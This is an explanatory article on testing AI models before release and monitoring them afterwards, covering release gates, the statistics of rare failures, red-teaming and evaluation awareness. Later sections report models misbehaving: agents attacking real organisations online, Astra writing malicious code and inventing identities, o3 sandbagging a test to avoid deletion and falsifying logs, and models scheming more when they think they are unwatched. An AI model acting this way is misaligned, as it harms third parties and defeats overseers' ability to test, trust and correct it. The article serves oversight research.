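# Testing AI systems before release and monitoring them in use: what each catches and misses

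## What are the two regimes, and when does deployment begin?

Developers and regulators can oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system in two main ways. In pre-deployment evaluation, they test the system before anyone relies on it and hold it back if it does badly. In post-deployment monitoring, they release it, watch how it behaves and step in when something goes wrong. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems currently available, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use both. The balance between the two determines how long a new model waits for release and whether testers or the public discover its faults first.

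Both ideas are older than AI. Testing before release comes from product approval, in which a regulator asks for evidence before a product such as a medicine goes on sale. Monitoring comes more from software operations. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, trace it to DevOps, which was taking hold by 2008 and builds automated checks into every stage of writing and running a program. MLOps later applied the same approach to machine-learning models. The two traditions overlap. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps tracking drugs' effects on the population after they go on sale.

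### What makes up an oversight regime

An oversight regime is a standing arrangement for using evidence about a system to make decisions about it. Four facts are enough to describe one: when the evidence is gathered, who gathers it, what they compare it with, and what decision it can trigger.

The fullest official definitions of when each regime applies come from Rao and colleagues, whose report the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. The report defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application", and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, of the system and the components it directly interacts with. This definition is broad enough to include both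 rerunning an earlier test on the live system and collecting reports of accidents. Pre-deployment evaluation covers the tests that people run before release to assess a system's capabilities and risks, mostly in controlled settings and, as Rao and colleagues note in their abstract, at several points before release.

The NIST report gives three reasons to measure a system again after deployment. The first is to check that it works as reliably in the world as it did in the laboratory. The second is to track unforeseen outputs, which will occur because the inputs keep changing and because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The third is that a system may have unexpected consequences once a business integrates it into a new setting.

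The people who gather the evidence differ mainly in how much of the system they can see. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own teams have the deepest view, with "white-box" access to the model's internals and training data. Regulators and trusted outside auditors typically get part of that, such as documentation or logs. Independent researchers and ordinary users have "black-box" access, meaning they see only what they type in and what comes out, but they may run into failures that never arise in a controlled test. A recent arrangement, the embedded assessment, lets outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which the research groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment (whether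 they behave as their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

A gate is a decision point that a system may not pass until someone has produced specified evidence and someone else has accepted it. The standard of comparison for a gate is often a threshold that the developer wrote down beforehand. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that the company rated Critical. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without someone guiding each step.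 The rating did not rule out a release, but it raised the safeguards required for one.

A monitor is a classifier, model or person that reviews a system's activity and flags what looks wrong. It more often compares that activity with a baseline of how the system behaved earlier, with some limit on how far it may drift. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether anyone had established such baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The choice of standard can determine the conclusion. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, in which both sides used the same data. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, so that a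 given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in either group.

A gate ends in permission, conditional permission or refusal. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting a deployment among the elements it identifies across twelve companies' policies. A monitor's flag usually leads to a smaller intervention. Software blocks one answer or pauses one session, or staff suspend an account. In a serious case, the developer restores the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. Fixing the fault itself is harder because, as Vadlamani and colleagues observe, a live system has to be corrected too quickly to retrain the whole model.

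The regimes differ mainly in when they act and therefore in what evidence they use. A gate acts before users are exposed to the system, so testers have to write the prompts, build simulated offices and computer networks, and infer from the results what real users will meet. A monitor uses the requests people actually send, but somebody may already have suffered a failure by the time it is flagged. A filter that stops a dangerous answer in mid-conversation shortens or eliminates that delay, but only for the dangers its builders designed it to recognise. People can also prepare for artificial tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about AI benchmarks.

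### The vocabulary of failure

Prevalence is the share of interactions in which a given failure occurs. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and fails in a particular way in one of every million, that failure occurs ten times a day. How much this matters depends on the failure's severity, meaning how much harm it does each time and whether anyone can undo it. Ten rude replies would be a nuisance, but accurate instructions for making a nerve agent could lead to a catastrophe. Much of the argument over the two regimes concerns failures that are both very rare and very harmful.

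A missed failure is a real fault that a test or monitor lets through. A false alarm is a flag on harmless activity. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed failures but interrupts more harmless work. OpenAI faced this trade-off when it built a monitor for a model that works unattended for long stretches. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the system to cut unnecessary interruptions. A test used as a release gate can make a similar mistake by failing a model that would have done no harm, which delays its release.

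Testers also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability test measures the most a model can achieve when testers try hard to get its best performance. A behaviour test measures what the model does in a given situation without that effort. A model might be able to write working attack code but never do so unasked, while a much weaker model might regularly report unfinished jobs as finished. Astra's Critical rating is a capability result, so it does not show how often the model would misbehave.

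Red-teaming is the search for failures by deliberate attack, carried out by people and increasingly by models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sealed training environment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. Red-teaming can be used in either regime, because the target may be a model awaiting release or one already in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and the monitoring of training and deployment, and treats each as limited.

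### One chatbot, from training to its next update

A hypothetical company is building Heron, a chatbot that answers questions, browses the web and runs code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. This example uses the same stages but splits external deployment in two.

Heron has no users during training, but there can still be a gate. Before the engineers continue a training run, reviewers can ask for a written argument that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats a full safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument like those used in aviation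 and nuclear power, as something to build towards. A monitor at this stage covers Heron's attempts at its practice tasks and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. It might catch Heron cheating on an exercise, or detect an internet connection that should not exist. In the second case, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's own system pages the security staff and automatically halts the job.

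Then the company's staff start using Heron for their own work. At this gate, the company needs to know whether Heron respects limits when it has access to real tools. OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how a new model tends to act in them. Once Heron is in use, monitoring covers real source code and messages between colleagues instead of exercises, and the worry is that Heron will send some of this material where it should not go. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly use their newest models in-house for weeks or months. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

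Suppose the company next offers Heron to one subscriber in a hundred. At this gate, it checks whether Heron can withstand people who want it to do harm, and whether any alert during staff use pointed to a problem that nobody has explained. Monitoring now covers, for the first time, customers who write in other languages, misunderstand the product or try to break it. The company can also compare complaints about Heron with complaints about the older model, which the other subscribers still have. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, recommends a step of this kind in its guidance for frontier models, so that developers can study a model's effects in limited, experimental settings before they consider full deployment.

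The most demanding checks come before public release. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outside parties to its own automated attacks, reviews the alerts from internal use again, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. After release, the monitor covers the full range of use and can find patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as one person spreading the parts of a cyberattack over several accounts. All this assumes that Heron runs on the company's own servers. If the company had published the trained parameters for anyone to download, its monitor could not track what people did with their copies, and the company could not roll those copies back.

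Three months later the engineers give Heron a friendlier manner and a memory of past conversations. The reviewers now have to decide whether this is still the same system. If it isn't, some or all of the tests need repeating. A monitor can help by comparing the two versions on similar traffic, but only once some users have the new one.

### Where deployment begins

Heron's story includes at least five gates, with monitoring throughout, so it doesn't fit the common picture of a single release day with testing before it and monitoring after. The usual terms, "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment", can also overlap. The NIST report uses "pre-deployment" for evaluations that come before release, but it starts the post-deployment period at partial working operation. A model that staff use for real work but the public cannot yet reach is therefore pre-deployment by the first definition and post-deployment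 by the second. Mythos Preview was in that position for at least six weeks.

The earlier date is better if exposure is what matters. Stein and Dunlop already count a model as available for use when it is available only inside a company. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes the move from sealed research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and code. Some people would require a delay at that point. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers use each saved version of a sufficiently capable model internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after they file its digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. Training could continue during the wait, because freezing it would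 give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

The line between testing and deployment is also unclear at later stages. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* distinguishes three kinds of deployment (internal, limited and controlled) from two kinds of release (closed and open). A staged rollout is both a test, because the company can still stop it, and a deployment, because real customers are using the system. Updates also blur the line, because each one is a new release that could justify another round of testing. The NIST report leaves open how large a change should trigger re-evaluation.

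Evidence from each regime can inform the other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and experience with other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments, so monitoring one model can inform the decision whether to release the next. In 2026 the company used such evidence on a single model. Limited internal use of its long-running system revealed kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of one action at a time. Before restoring limited access, it tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

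## How rare a failure can testing before release find?

Staff who used OpenAI's long-running system encountered failures that its tests had missed. Tests miss failures partly because they cover few queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day. A fault that occurs once in a million exchanges will probably not appear in a test of that size, but it will appear many times a day after release.

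### What a clean run shows

Suppose a model fails in a particular way in a share p of its exchanges, counting one message and its answer as one exchange. A single test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers see the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When a failure has a small probability p of occurring in each exchange, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent exchanges is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. If the failure occurs on average once in a million exchanges and testers run a million, they should expect one failure but have only a 63% chance of seeing any. This is because some runs of that size would contain two or three failures and others would contain none.

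When a test finds no failures, testers can still calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This is the rate p at which n trials would all pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

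If a test of one million exchanges finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but a million samples are too few to establish that. A failure that occurs in one of every ten million exchanges on average has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the test, but it would occur about 100 times a day in the service. The same formula gives the other figures below.

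| Prevalence | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Chance of appearing in 1 million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures a day in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 30 million | 100 |
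| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3 billion | 1 |

All these figures depend on testers recognising every failure they see. If the model that grades the answers flags only half of the failures, the upper bound after a million exchanges with none flagged doubles to six in a million.

A clean test result should also do little to change a reviewer's mind about failures that are rare relative to the size of the test. A test of a million exchanges is certain to be clean if the model never fails, and about 90% likely to be clean if it fails once in ten million exchanges, so a clean result favours the model that never fails by a factor of only 1.1. If the alternative were one failure in 100,000 exchanges, the factor would be about 22,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the harm rate below which no benchmark of feasible size gives adequate evidence of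 safety. Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Why test inputs have to resemble real use

A failure's prevalence depends on what people ask as well as on the model. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for the mix of inputs in the test, and that bound applies to the service only if testers draw their inputs at random from what real users send. Suppose a chatbot fails only in very long conversations, which make up 1% of the total, and in one of every hundred of those. It then fails in one of every 10,000 conversations overall, or 100,000 times in a billion. Testers who used only short conversations could run millions of them without seeing the failure.

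Much smaller differences, such as the wording of a request, can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open-weight model, would answer harmfully about once in a million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but about one time in five when asked one paraphrase of the same question. A test set containing only the first wording would have made the model look very safe.

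Asking each question only once also misses failures, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Those 10,000 answers don't count as 10,000 independent trials of a public service, since they all respond to the same request.

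OpenAI's researchers have tried to make test inputs representative by replaying real conversations with a new model, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Even with this method, the lowest failure rate they counted as detectable was about 0.003%, or 30,000 failures in a billion messages. Representative inputs make the statistics valid, but testers still need a very large number of them to find a rare failure. Users' requests also change after release, and a model may behave differently in a test that it recognises as artificial.

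### Searching for failures on purpose

A random sample has to be huge to catch a rare failure, because almost everything in it is harmless. Red-teamers instead try the requests, disguises and situations that seem most likely to make the model fail, and adapt each attempt to what they learned from the last one. If they get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent more than once, they have shown that the failure exists, however rare it is. The developer can then work on it before release.

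Red-teaming can't show how often a failure will happen. If 40 out of 200 attacks succeed, the 20% success rate depends as much on the attackers' choice of prompts as on the model's weaknesses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming shifts the sample towards prompts that work, so it shows where and how a model fails but not the probability of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can help prepare for quantitative tests.

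For deliberate misuse, not knowing how often a failure occurs in ordinary traffic may not matter much. Someone who wants nerve-agent instructions can look for a prompt that works, then reuse it and post it online. People can then trigger the failure whenever they want, even if it almost never occurred in ordinary traffic. Frequency matters more for accidents, such as a coding agent occasionally deleting the wrong files, because nobody is trying to cause them and the harm depends on how often they happen.

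A red team that finds nothing has shown much less than one that succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions against taking such a result as evidence of low risk, because it can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that failures that emerge only in rare situations are particularly difficult because it is often unclear how to look for them. Kaur adds that a high success rate doesn't make an attack informative. If an attack breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its success provides no evidence about which kind the testers have.

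### Estimating what is too rare to see

Some newer methods search for failures while keeping track of how probable they are. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times likelier than the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and it measures the risk for a given question, so testers still have to know which questions people will ask.

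Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each of which testers can estimate from a modest sample. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and the pattern holds for two more steps, the most extreme answers have a probability of one in 10,000. The method found runaway answers in ten open-weight models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often these failures occur in deployment.

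Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not appeared in testing. For each query they measured an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both draw a refusal in testing even though one has a failure probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion, a difference that is lost if testers record only pass or fail. In most experiments, the researchers used the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce one particular harmful sentence, so they did not have to sample huge numbers of answers.

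Jones and colleagues then used only the ten worst queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, implies that the largest values in many kinds of sample grow in a regular way as the sample grows. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

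Suppose the fitted line gives a failure probability of 10^−6 for the worst query in a hundred and 10^−4 for the worst in a thousand. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the pattern continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Testers who had seen only refusals from a thousand queries would therefore have reason to expect failures once the system received many more.

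To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared predictions from small subsets with the results in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether to release a model. A simpler statistical model gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

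The same method can forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole set of queries. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula from the start of this section with a separate probability for each query. With enough queries, it can be high even when each one is unlikely to fail. The researchers also tested the method on choices that would be worrying even without a malicious user, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, but the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

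These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, that users do not adapt their attacks to the model, and that the ten worst test queries already lie on the line that rarer ones will follow. If a failure has a separate cause, such as a trigger phrase that none of the test queries contains, there may be no trend to extend. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and they did not have the data to check that.

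### What capability tests can establish

Capability tests need far fewer trials because they measure the best a model can do. One unaided success proves the ability, while a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed better instructions, more time or different tools. A capability result is therefore a lower bound, and how close it is to the model's real limit depends on how well testers draw the ability out.

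In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed Zero Energy's design and nobody had planted a way in.

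AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the target network without human help on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

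Twelve runs are enough for this purpose, though they would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to successes. A model with a true success rate below about 78% on the range would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence because, as AISI notes, the model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

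The test can't show whether the models would escape detection on a live company network, or how often customers would get this kind of help from the public version. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The simulated network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate ones.

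The result also does not show how much more the models could do. AISI describes it as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI had spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time it was used. A test that a model always passes can no longer measure improvement. Larger collections of tasks leave more room to measure it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

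AISI learned what it did without a real company losing any data, but that depends on keeping the simulation sealed. Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy runs, but in an earlier test AISI had left it on to imitate the tools an attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a single cyber challenge. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring of the tests and resumed most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

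### The case for testing first

Testing before release is the only check that happens before users and the public are exposed to the system. Finding a failure after release is tolerable if a chatbot is rude to one person in a million, because the developer can read the complaints and correct it. If a model can break into company networks, the first warning may be a successful attack, and withdrawing the model afterwards won't recover the stolen data. For harms like this, even a slow and imperfect test has an advantage that better monitoring can't fully match.

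A capability test can also avoid the sample-size problem when the harm requires a skill that few models have. A model that cannot plan and carry out an intrusion will not do so in any of a billion conversations, however people phrase their requests. A dozen well-designed runs can therefore provide evidence about a danger that a million random conversations would probably miss. Failed runs are weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. If it does succeed, the testers know enough to demand stronger safeguards without first estimating how many users will ask for an attack.

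OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August 2026 after preliminary tests. The tests had not established that the model had reached the Critical threshold, but OpenAI said it could not rule that out. Days later, the company gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, to help companies prepare for autonomous attacks, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This allowed preparations to begin before Astra, the stronger model, was released.

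## Do models behave in tests as they do in real use?

A release test is useful only if the model would act much the same way after release. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. Tests of behaviour are less reliable because, if a model can tell that a situation is staged, its good conduct may show only how it acts when it thinks it is being tested.

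Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Discussions of it often merge three claims: that models can detect tests, that they mention this in their reasoning, and that they act differently as a result. There is strong evidence that models can detect tests. Researchers have also recorded many cases of models mentioning this in their reasoning, although models detect more tests than they mention. Several experiments show that awareness can change behaviour, but the size of the effect varies widely between models, and awareness does not always make a model look safer.

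### Can models tell?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the 0.92 of the human judges. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

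Newer models can almost always recognise many standard tests as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and classify each one. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

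It is easier for a model to identify a test when asked directly about a finished transcript than to notice one while working on something else. But evidence from inside models suggests that they do distinguish tests from real use without being asked. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model appeared "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage".

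### Do they say so?

Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research did this with a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results. At high reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples included reasoning that mentioned being in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

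These remarks made an otherwise encouraging result hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Apollo had only three days for its tests and saw so much evaluation awareness, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Models rarely make such remarks in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found them in only 0.018% of GPT-5.2's real conversations, compared with 26.8% of its runs on tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

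*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's research blog, studies where this kind of reasoning comes from. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. The term covers more than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys a rule only because a monitor might catch it breaking the rule is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested.

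Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at successive points in the part of its training that rewarded success at difficult tasks, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this phase included no such tests. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the change, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same. They suspect that training favours metagaming because working out how a task is scored helps a model score well.

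A model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. In AISI's tests, cited by O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Tracking only these disclosures would have wrongly suggested that evaluation awareness was declining.

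Training can make a model's silence about oversight even harder to interpret. One scenario in OpenAI's metagaming study pushed o3 to falsify a log after it had recorded values over a limit. Between the end of the early training phase and release, the rate of metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

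Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 that included scenarios about blackmail and murder, because it did not trust the model's behaviour in the tests to represent what it would do in real situations of that kind. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised many others without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

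### Do they act differently?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only what a model believes about its situation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two such experiments from a study of scheming. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about evaluation from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted similar remarks from its other transcripts.

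Anthropic has tried altering a model's internal activity to change its belief that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes suppressing a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes testing from conversation. The model then mentioned evaluation less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The suppression may also have affected the model in other ways, so a changed belief about being tested may not explain the whole increase.

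A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models on a task that contained a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative".

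Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest across peralice's wider set of planted temptations, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it exploited weaknesses in a public programming task where nobody had planted a trap. This suggests that its good record came partly from recognising the planted temptations, although one extra task is not enough to show how much.

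Developers' own estimates of the effect are smaller or missing. Anthropic said that evaluation awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot use the 43% figure to correct the other results.

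Models might even behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it took malicious actions outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. These included writing malicious code for other people's software projects and inventing identities to deceive the developers. A more explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it.

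If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI did not yet know how much this belief influenced the model. It also noted that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that tends to make the same mistake could do real damage because it thinks it is in a test.

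A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability tests. O'Brien describes an experiment in which o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a similar test from OpenAI's metagaming study, the released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the early training phase. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can therefore reflect deliberate underperformance as well as limited ability.

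### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from past conversations. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation, which uses a new model to replay those conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests, and Williams and colleagues give the full procedure, which has five steps.

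The testers first take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In one, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to look up two train fares and work out the difference over a year. The testers delete everything after the user's last message.

Next, they have the new model write the missing reply. In this example, GPT-5.4 would see the user's messages and GPT-5.2's earlier answers, then work out the difference itself.

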